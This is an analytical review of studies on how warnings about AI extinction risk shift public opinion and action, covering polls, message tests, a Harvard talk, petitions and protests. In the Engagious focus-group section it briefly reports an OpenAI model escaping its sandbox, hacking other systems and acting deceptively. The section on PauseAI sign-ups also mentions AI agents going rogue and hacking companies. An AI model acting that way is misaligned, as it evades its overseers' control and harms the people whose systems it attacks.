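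Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and slightly more after the stories about one person (regression coefficient = 0.06, *p* = 0.016). Readers found those stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Whether the risk felt controllable made almost no difference. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story set in the future, so readers can find a story vivid even when its victim is hypothetical.

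None of these stories was about extinction, which has had no victims yet and would leave no survivors to interview. A campaigner can invent a family and describe its last day, but that tends to make people more suspicious that the message is science fiction. People may also respond better to a different subject than to a better story about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility with 1,063 respondents.

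### When counterarguments follow

In politics somebody usually replies to a warning, but the Zurich headlines and the Oxford articles included no reply. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, came across the effect of replies by accident. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered, often called p(doom). They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again.

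In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop and removed them. In the main poll, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

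If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as lopsided as 21 to seven would occur in about one in 80 polls. The fall in the first poll was therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so something else about the first 40 people could explain the difference.

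The small rise in the main poll is also somewhat suspect, because some of what looks like persuasion in such a poll is just people giving slightly different answers to the same question. People who answered with a slider changed their numbers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. As a check, one of the eleven "arguments" that AI might threaten humanity said only that AI would contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising estimates.

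The comparison still matters for campaigners, because the average effect of an unanswered argument was so small that a little opposition could cancel it. One reader of the results suggested adding a rebuttal after each counterargument, to test whether people were weighing the arguments or just siding with whichever came last. AI Impacts had not tried that, but the audience at Harvard heard a similar exchange.

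### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from academics and people who work on AI safety. The audience had 13 minutes for questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the anonymous survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk.

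For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The extinction-by-default narrative is also conditional, so this question came closer to it than any other in these surveys. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

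The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs and 54 chose the same range as before. The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Prior exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
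| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before. Kestin and Soares emphasize that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic than the change in the mean. Because the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next, a few people crossing a boundary were enough to move it 20 points.

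People who knew little were the easiest to persuade, as one would expect if experienced listeners had heard the arguments before. All the groups started with about the same estimates, so high starting estimates do not explain why the experts' estimates failed to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to objections, such as the idea that a model trained on human writing might understand human values better than older kinds of AI. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, and nobody checked whether the ten were experts. The survey also asked about prior exposure only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have concluded that they had known very little. This would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

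The audience was already unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate of the danger, assuming unimpeded development, was 50%. The median AI researcher gave an estimate of 5% in 2023 when asked a similar question without that assumption. People who find the idea that AI could end humanity absurd rarely attend such events, so this one could not show much about how they would react.

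Kestin and Soares also had no control group. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of attending an event, they would have needed similar people who attended a talk on something else, or who answered the same questions twice with nothing in between. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even on an anonymous form. Forty people answered the survey before the event but not the one after. If people who weren't convinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high.

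Soares also had a stake in the result. He gave the talk, co-wrote the book and the survey report, and runs the organization whose argument the audience was judging. This doesn't cast doubt on the raw counts, but the way the report presents them deserves a close look. For example, the report says the data favour a real shift by 3,734 to 1. This figure compares pure chance with whichever hypothesis fits the data best, chosen after the fact, which always overstates the support for that hypothesis. The figure also doesn't show why people moved, since politeness would produce the same ratio as a good argument. To their credit, Kestin and Soares discuss the self-selected audience, the social pressure and the missing answers.

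The counterarguments seem to have reversed the effect in AI Impacts' first poll, but they did not at Harvard. Soares could answer each objection as it came up, while AI Impacts' participants read the objections last and saw no reply. The message may therefore remain persuasive in a debate if an advocate is there to respond, but this is only a guess because the two audiences differed so much. An advocate is also seldom present when a voter comes across a hostile column or a joke.

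After the event, 96% of the Harvard audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. However, the statement does not call for a halt to AI development, and nobody asked the audience whether they supported a ban or whether they now felt that nothing could be done.

### Earlier tests and how long the effects last

Researchers began testing such messages before most people had used a chatbot. Obozintsev had students read news-style articles that presented AI as social progress, as runaway science or as both, and found almost no effect on their opinions. In 2021, Brewer, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Delaware reported an experiment in a nationally representative American survey. One group read a single sentence saying that, according to some, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The sentence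 seems to have had very little effect on support for developing AI, which was 55% in that group, 58% among people who read no such sentence and 59% among those who read a sentence about progress.

Longer texts had a somewhat larger effect. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,600 readers of his blog to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, a nearly random method. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, argued that we may not be living in a computer simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, with no significant differences between the four AI essays.

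A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. This is the best evidence that a warning about AI can have an effect beyond the day people read it. However, about 2,350 people returned for the second survey, and those who found the subject tiresome may have dropped out. The participants were also devoted readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, and 60% already knew the debate at least fairly well. The effect of the same essay might fade sooner among the general public.

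The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that tries to raise awareness of these risks, measured larger changes. In the study described in its *Paper Summary* (2023), 500 Americans and Dutch people watched a video or read an article from the mainstream media, with 50 people in each survey. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. The study had no control group that answered the question twice without seeing a video or article, so some of the rise may come from people working out what the researchers hoped to find.

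That problem is worse when researchers ask people whether a text has changed their minds. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement on AI safety, gave 100 people one of four short texts and asked how it had affected them. Seventy-nine percent said they had become more concerned, and 2% said they had become less so. When AI Impacts instead compared people's estimates before and after an argument presented without a rebuttal, 20% of the estimates had risen and 15% had fallen. Different texts may explain part of the gap, but people who have just read a warning know which answer is expected of them. Twenty of Wilson's participants were also friends and relatives.

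| Study | Message | Sample | Control | Outcome | Effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Long essays on AI risk | About 3,600 blog readers | Unrelated essay | Concern, 1–10 | +0.5 | Two-thirds left after a month |
| Brewer and Wilson | One sentence on dangers, including the end of humanity | Representative US survey | No sentence | Support for developing AI | 55%, against 58% | None |
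| Existential Risk Observatory | News articles and videos | 500 Americans and Dutch | None | Chance of extinction from AI | 13.5% to 20.3% | None |
| Oxford dissertation | Fear, hope and mixed articles | 1,200 Americans | Yes | Share giving the highest risk rating | 9% after fear article, against 2% | None |
| Victim stories | Present harms and chemical weapons | 1,794 people in three countries | Same stories told with statistics | Concern about AI risks | Slightly higher with one victim | None |
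| Hoes and Gilardi | Five catastrophe headlines | 10,800 Americans and Britons | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | None |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | 500 Americans in main poll | Argument about music | p(doom) | +1.3 points | None |
| Wilson | One of four short texts | 100 Americans | None | Self-reported change in concern | 79% more concerned | None |
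| Kestin and Soares | Talk and debate on the extinction-by-default narrative | 89 people at a Harvard event | None | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points | None |

The two largest increases in estimated probability, at Harvard and in the Dutch group's surveys, come from studies without a control group. In studies that assigned readings at random or nearly at random, the effects were mostly small, at half a point on a ten-point scale on the blog and a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in Zurich. The Oxford fear article had a larger effect among the small minority of readers who ended up at the top of the scale. These results offer little support for campaigners who expect a leaflet to convert sceptics, or for critics who expect it to put off the average reader.

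### "Could" or "will"

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either that AI *could* cause extinction or that it *will* unless development stops. The disagreement between MIRI and its milder allies is largely about that difference. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (June 2026) is a randomized study comparing briefings that describe AI systems in more or less human terms. It is relevant to one feature of the extinction narrative, the claims about what an AI would want. But all the briefings were about risks, and they did not vary in how certain they made the harm sound.

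The existing results are mixed. In the Oxford experiment, the most frightening article won the most support for a pause, which suggests that a stronger claim could win more. But the same article lost credibility, and a claim of certainty might lose much more, since readers know that experts disagree.

In AI Impacts' polls, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. It said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". One reader pointed out that many participants had started with a higher estimate (the median was 11%), so the experts' figure may have lowered theirs. If people do adjust their estimates towards a number they read, MIRI's "upward of 90%" would raise them, unless people found it so implausible that they ignored it.

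A direct test would compare two texts by the same writer that demand the same worldwide ban and differ only in whether they describe extinction without it as possible or certain. Readers would say whether they support the ban, trust the writer and think anything can still be done, then answer again a month later. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in support, researchers would need about 1,600 people per version, fewer in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on Prolific. At that rate, the first round would cost only about $5,000.

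## Which AI messages people find convincing, and why some dismiss extinction

Several organisations have tried to find out whether warnings about extinction or other concerns about AI are more convincing, by asking people to rank short messages or by watching them react to longer ones. Most of these organisations want AI to be regulated rather than halted, and most of their texts were milder than the message that AI will cause human extinction unless development stops.

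### How best-worst ranking works

When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to nearly everything. Best-worst ranking, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces them to choose. A respondent sees a few messages, picks the most and the least compelling, and then does the same with another few. In the simplest scoring method, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling.

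Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages and make these (invented) choices:

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Someone who picks jobs as the best of the four messages and extinction as the worst has settled five of the six possible comparisons, all but the one between children and weapons. Researchers can therefore compare a long list of messages without asking anyone to rank the whole list.

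The scores always add up to zero, however, so one message would have come first and another last whether all four had horrified everyone or bored them. The gaps between scores can also exaggerate small differences in effect. Suppose 10% of people sign a petition after reading nothing, 14% after reading about jobs and 13% after reading about extinction. If most readers noticed that the jobs message was slightly better, extinction would get a very low score despite working almost as well.

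### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used this method with 1,063 Americans, weighting the answers by age, education, 2024 vote and other characteristics. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

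The message about jobs had the highest average score, and the one about children also scored very well. The message about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

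One message on mental health read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It was so unpopular that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two mental health messages averaged zero, meaning people picked them as the best about as often as the worst. With only three messages per theme, one odd sentence can change a theme's rank. But jobs and children beat the other themes whether the messages described a risk, appealed to consensus or told a story, so clumsy wording probably doesn't explain all of extinction's poor result.

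Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk a "diffuse, long-term" threat. MIRI doesn't describe it that way, so the study's result applies more to the message that AI poses a risk of extinction than to the narrative that AI will cause extinction by default.

News coverage may also have helped the messages about children. Two months earlier, newspapers had covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death became part of a public argument about chatbots. People in the team's focus groups repeatedly brought up his case and a similar one. The test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, and nobody appears to have repeated it since.

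### From a low rank to a strategy

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk would be hard to create and might even be counterproductive. The second claim goes well beyond their data, because showing that a message does harm requires a comparison group that read no messages, and everyone in their test read dozens.

The researchers also measured what people thought would move them to act, which can differ from what actually does. Their focus groups give reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

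Average scores also favour messages that most people like a little, while a protest movement depends on the few who care a lot. A message about extinction that failed to move 95 people but turned five into committed campaigners could rank last and still be the best way to start a movement. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that warnings of mortal danger moved people already working on AI safety, including themselves, to act. They take this as a sign that such people are unusual, which may be right, but a movement can still recruit them.

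The purpose of the action also matters. Somebody who signs a petition because of lost jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help against catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could achieve no more than age limits for chatbots. Soares objects that campaigns against deepfakes could succeed without slowing superintelligence, and the same objection applies to campaigns about jobs.

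The paper offers three psychological reasons for the low appeal of extinction messages. People avoid thinking about death, as terror management theory holds. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI.

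The ranking fits the first reason poorly. Weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind directly, and participants associated the theme of children with teenagers who had killed themselves, yet both themes ranked above inequality, which is less closely tied to death. The third reason fits better, because people know children and have read about the two boys. The authors also discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about a nuclear war that had never happened. They respond that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, messages about extinction might become more effective once people have seen something that resembles its beginning.

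The paper came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public to demand regulation and take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look unpersuasive. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from its survey in five countries, and the paper presents the message test as validation of that advice. Because Seismic had a strategy to defend, it may have been too quick to read the ranking as proof of it.

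A later British trial provides a partial check. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

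Extinction came last again, in another country and with a different method, so its low rank is less likely to be an accident of wording. Jobs did much worse than in the American test, which had no environmental theme. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled the results. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, and the real differences could be large or small.

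Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. This is a correlation, but it may help explain the order, since it is easier to be angry with the owner of a noisy data centre than with a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Campaigners could try directing anger at the companies racing to build it. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had promised campaigners evidence they could use immediately to make such choices.

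### The reasons people give

For its 2023 study *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities directly asked people why they rejected the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In a new sample of Americans, 31.2%, or a little over 300 people, disagreed with it. Researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and some fitted more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked | Example |
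|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 3% | "AI will always rely on humans." |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
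| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 2% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The third column is the second multiplied by 31.2%. Outright rejection was rare. About 7% of the whole sample gave disbelief in extinction as a reason, and about 1% mentioned science fiction, so few people responded with the mockery that critics of the message predict. More people may have thought this without writing it down. The statement was also mild, and a claim that everyone will die would presumably draw more disbelief.

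The most common objection came partly from the statement's wording, since many people replied that AI did not belong alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some might still have supported action on AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention. Among people who disagreed, younger ones were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI to other great threats may cause a backlash, but notes that people could reject the comparison and remain just as worried about AI. Campaigners could avoid the problem by leaving out the comparison, as MIRI's central claim does.

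The people who wrote "not yet" often seemed to think that a future danger needs no attention now. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation for text messages. Some may have failed to grasp exponential growth, as Trippenbach and colleagues would predict, but people could also have had other reasons to doubt that AI would improve quickly. Rethink Priorities advises campaigners to explain why preparation has to begin early, as MIRI already does.

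Other objections rested on beliefs about computers. One person asked why somebody couldn't simply switch the machine off, and another thought AI would do only what people programmed it to do. Advocates have standard replies to both, but Rethink Priorities did not test whether these replies change anyone's mind.

A few of the answers show that the usual labels fit individuals poorly. One respondent rejected the warning, disliking the "doom and gloom" and wanting more attention to AI's advantages, but also expressed a kind of fatalism by adding that whatever AI becomes is inevitable.

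People may not know, or may not admit, why they reject a frightening idea. Some who wrote that other problems were more pressing may have been avoiding the subject out of fear, which Witte calls fear control. The coding does not distinguish them from people who had weighed the priorities calmly. It also dates from 2023, when complaints about Siri were more persuasive than they would be now.

### Company leaders and a real incident

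In the summer of 2026, some people who thought the danger implausible took it more seriously after hearing about something that had already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows researchers which passages persuade them.

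The first script, in late July, argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a short account of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

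The incident may not fully explain the improvement, because the August script differed in other ways too. It included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make a serious risk look like a Hollywood plot, but in these groups the films seem to have given people a familiar way to think about it. Engagious also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think this had happened to them, and instead claimed that AI is dehumanizing.

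The executives' warnings failed to persuade conservatives, which is consistent with Politico's finding that about a quarter of Americans regard such warnings as marketing, and with the AI Impacts polls, in which appeals to expert opinion did poorly. These results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a researcher who gives up a job to speak out. Coxon resigned less than three weeks after the last group met, so Engagious could not have tested a warning from him.

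Engagious recommends a script that begins with problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then moves to the Hugging Face incident. The script then covers future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humanity on its own. It ends with specific rules. Engagious says this order worked with men and women of both ideologies. It had expected to need the present harms first to gain credibility, but it does not report trying any other order, so a script that opened with the incident might have done just as well.

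The six rules were far milder than a superintelligence ban:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- Companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

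In July, participants supported these rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners who want only such rules may therefore not need to mention extinction. Those seeking a worldwide halt cannot rely on present harms in the same way, but Engagious does not report asking anyone about a halt.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures, but some doubted that the government would enforce them properly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In fear-appeal terms, she accepted the threat but had little confidence in the response. Some conservative men said that American rules would not bind China. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which is encouraging for MIRI, although they had not heard an argument for banning superintelligence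 everywhere.

All of this comes from a two-page summary that gives no dial scores or number of participants and names no sponsor. Focus groups are good for finding which words confuse or annoy people, but they are too small to estimate how the public would react, and participants influence each other. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script that argued against regulation and promised dramatic gains in health, food and wealth, which participants did not believe. A capable opponent of regulation would probably write a more convincing script.

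### Telling people that AI is not conscious

Some messaging advice is meant to make people worry less about extinction. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wants the public to pay more attention to biased AI in policing, health care and child welfare. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it is not aware or conscious as humans are.

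In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could take over seemed reassured by this and began to talk about AI as a technology humans can control. Concrete examples of unfair treatment also moved the conversation from existential threats to preventing harm. FrameWorks counts both changes as successes, whereas MIRI would count the first as a failure.

The reassurance depends on the assumption that only a conscious machine could take over. MIRI's argument is about what a system does, so it applies whether or not the system is conscious. Some of the people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement made the same assumption when they pointed out that computers have no emotions. Advocates of a halt would probably do well to address this assumption early, before someone else uses it to reassure people.

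The FrameWorks Institute published its findings in 2026 but ran its survey experiments from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before the release of ChatGPT. It randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read one of several short messages or nothing. The effects were small. According to the institute's methods supplement, explaining how people design, test and use AI reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% in one version and 6% in another.

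The first of the three surveys also asked about halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete. This question is the closest FrameWorks came to asking about a pause, but the supplement's four graphs of results cover only beliefs about bias and human involvement.

In its summary of the report, the FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from narratives of "inevitable harms". None of the 32 messages in the experiments described harm as inevitable or mentioned extinction, so this advice does not come from comparing fatalistic and hopeful texts. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute's guide for campaigners, goes further and says that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear". The evidence on fear comes from conversations with 36 people in focus groups and from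 one-on-one interviews. There is less evidence on fatalism. The surveys asked whether society could reduce bias in AI, but not whether anyone could still prevent extinction.

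## Whether alarmed people act, look away or give up

When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI, they asked people which ones would make them act, but did not check whether anyone did. Someone can agree with a petition and still not sign it. Campaigners for a halt need people to sign, march and vote, and the message that most people agree with may not be the one that gets the most people to act.

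### Agreeing and signing

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both agreement and action in two experiments on British adults, with 8,000 and 9,950 participants (some took part in both). Participants spent about seven minutes chatting with an AI chatbot, which either tried to persuade them to support a real petition or, in the control group, discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. All participants could then sign the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

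The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conversations that most increased support for a petition did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

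Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies (by 16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments increased it by 20.6. Two other strategies, arousing empathy and outrage and explaining how individual actions produce results, resemble ideas from research on fear appeals. Both increased signing, but by less than planning or commitments did.

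The lack of a significant correlation doesn't rule out a modest link between agreeing and signing, which could easily have gone undetected. With eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to reach significance, and the strategies differed much less in the signatures they produced than in their effect on support.

The team also found that support rose mainly among people who had not already backed the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. I find this result more useful, although it comes from an exploratory analysis. If the same is true of AI, a good argument for a halt would persuade some sceptics who then do nothing, while a prompt with no new argument would get existing sympathisers to act. Polls already find majorities for some kinds of pause, so campaigners may have more to gain from the prompt.

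None of the ten petitions was about stopping AI development. One opposed facial recognition, and others concerned trees, pigs and child poverty. The closest to the subject of human extinction was a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament petition against the risk of nuclear war, which appeared only in the first experiment. The researchers also paid people to take part, and signing takes a minute or two, so the experiments provide little evidence about who would spend a day marching.

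### Signatures and new members

The best-known petition against superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. That is close to what MIRI wants, but the stated reasons are much broader. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security before "even potential human extinction". A signature is therefore evidence that someone supports a ban, but only weak evidence that they fear extinction.

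More than 800 people had signed the statement by the day of publication, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement's website later gave a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website appears to give 134,015, which is probably the more recent count, since the list includes a declaration from March 2026. Both website totals come from the campaigners.

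Even the higher figure equals only about one signature for every 2,000 American adults, and not all the signers are American. In contrast, 68% of likely voters told Data for Progress that they supported a pause combined with a permanent ban. Most of those supporters have probably never seen the petition, so the gap does not measure apathy. Neither signature total is dated, so they cannot show whether the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought in more signatures.

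*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), published in a London local newspaper on 18 September, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British branch in recent days. Two people had attended the group's first protest, in 2023. Its director, Joseph Miller, credited Coxon for the growth, saying "Suddenly the message clicks."

The figure is vague and presumably came from the group itself, and signing up online is easy. It is still the best sign that warnings of extinction can get people to act. But Foot mentions two causes: the warning of a 10% chance of extinction, and the news that AI agents had gone rogue and hacked companies. Engagious found that a real incident made future dangers seem more plausible to its focus groups, so the hacking may have prompted many of the sign-ups.

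The message these people heard was also stronger than "AI could cause extinction" but weaker than the extinction-by-default narrative. Miller called a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat optimistic" if development continues, but said he did not expect extinction because people would realise the danger and stop. He also argued that a pause is easier to ask for than action on climate change, since nobody has to use less energy. His message combined a frightening threat with a remedy that sounds achievable, which should work well, judging by the fear-appeal experiments.

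### Who turns up

Protests followed quickly. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in mid-September to demand stronger safeguards. On 20 October, a new American organisation, Irreplaceable, held a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses to "freeze" AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. That is a small crowd for the industry's home city, but a Tuesday count at one site does not show national turnout.

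The walkout shows how hard it is to tell why people protest. Irreplaceable recruited people on its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, by quoting someone who "earnestly" believed AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10%. But the partners included National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and KQED saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Some protesters may have feared extinction and carried a sign about water, but a headcount doesn't measure why people came.

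PauseAI's own march in London on 21 November had a clearer purpose. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report in Albanian, put attendance in the hundreds, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, told Anadolu that he knew the danger sounded crazy and like science fiction, but that many experts were warning about it. The appeal to expert opinion had worked for him, although it did badly in AI Impacts' polls.

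Mills reported that two weeks later hundreds of people marched through the same city behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug UK organised the march to demand regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres. The earlier march, about advanced AI, and this one, largely about AI's environmental harms, drew crowds of roughly similar size.

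| Date | Action | Number | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest | 2 | Campaigner |
| After October 2025 | Signatures on the superintelligence statement | 71,390 | Campaigners' statement website |
| Probably March 2026 or later | Signatures on the same statement | 134,015 | Campaigners' list of letters |
| September 2026 | Signing up with PauseAI UK | "Tens of thousands" | Foot, probably from the campaigners |
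| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, at OpenAI's office only | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march in London | Hundreds | Anadolu Agency |
| 21 November 2026 | Same march | Around 1,000 | Mills, source of estimate unclear |
| 5 December 2026 | March about regulation and data centres | Hundreds | Mills |

At most one in 20 of the people who signed up in September marched two months later, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 and that all of the 1,000 marchers were September recruits. Many recruits live far from London, and most people who support any campaign online don't march for it. But a politician watching the November march would have seen only hundreds of people.

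Small crowds also give critics something to ridicule. Welborn (2026) mocked a September protest in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog HotAir. People who already suspect that the alarm is a stunt may take a poor turnout as confirmation.

### Searching for "AI extinction"

Searching online is a form of action that takes less effort than marching, and people do it in private. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google Trends data from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and then fell. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

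A smaller peak came in August 2025, but it coincided with a far larger jump in searches for "AI suicide" after newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues think this suggests that one death moved the public more than years of warnings about human extinction.

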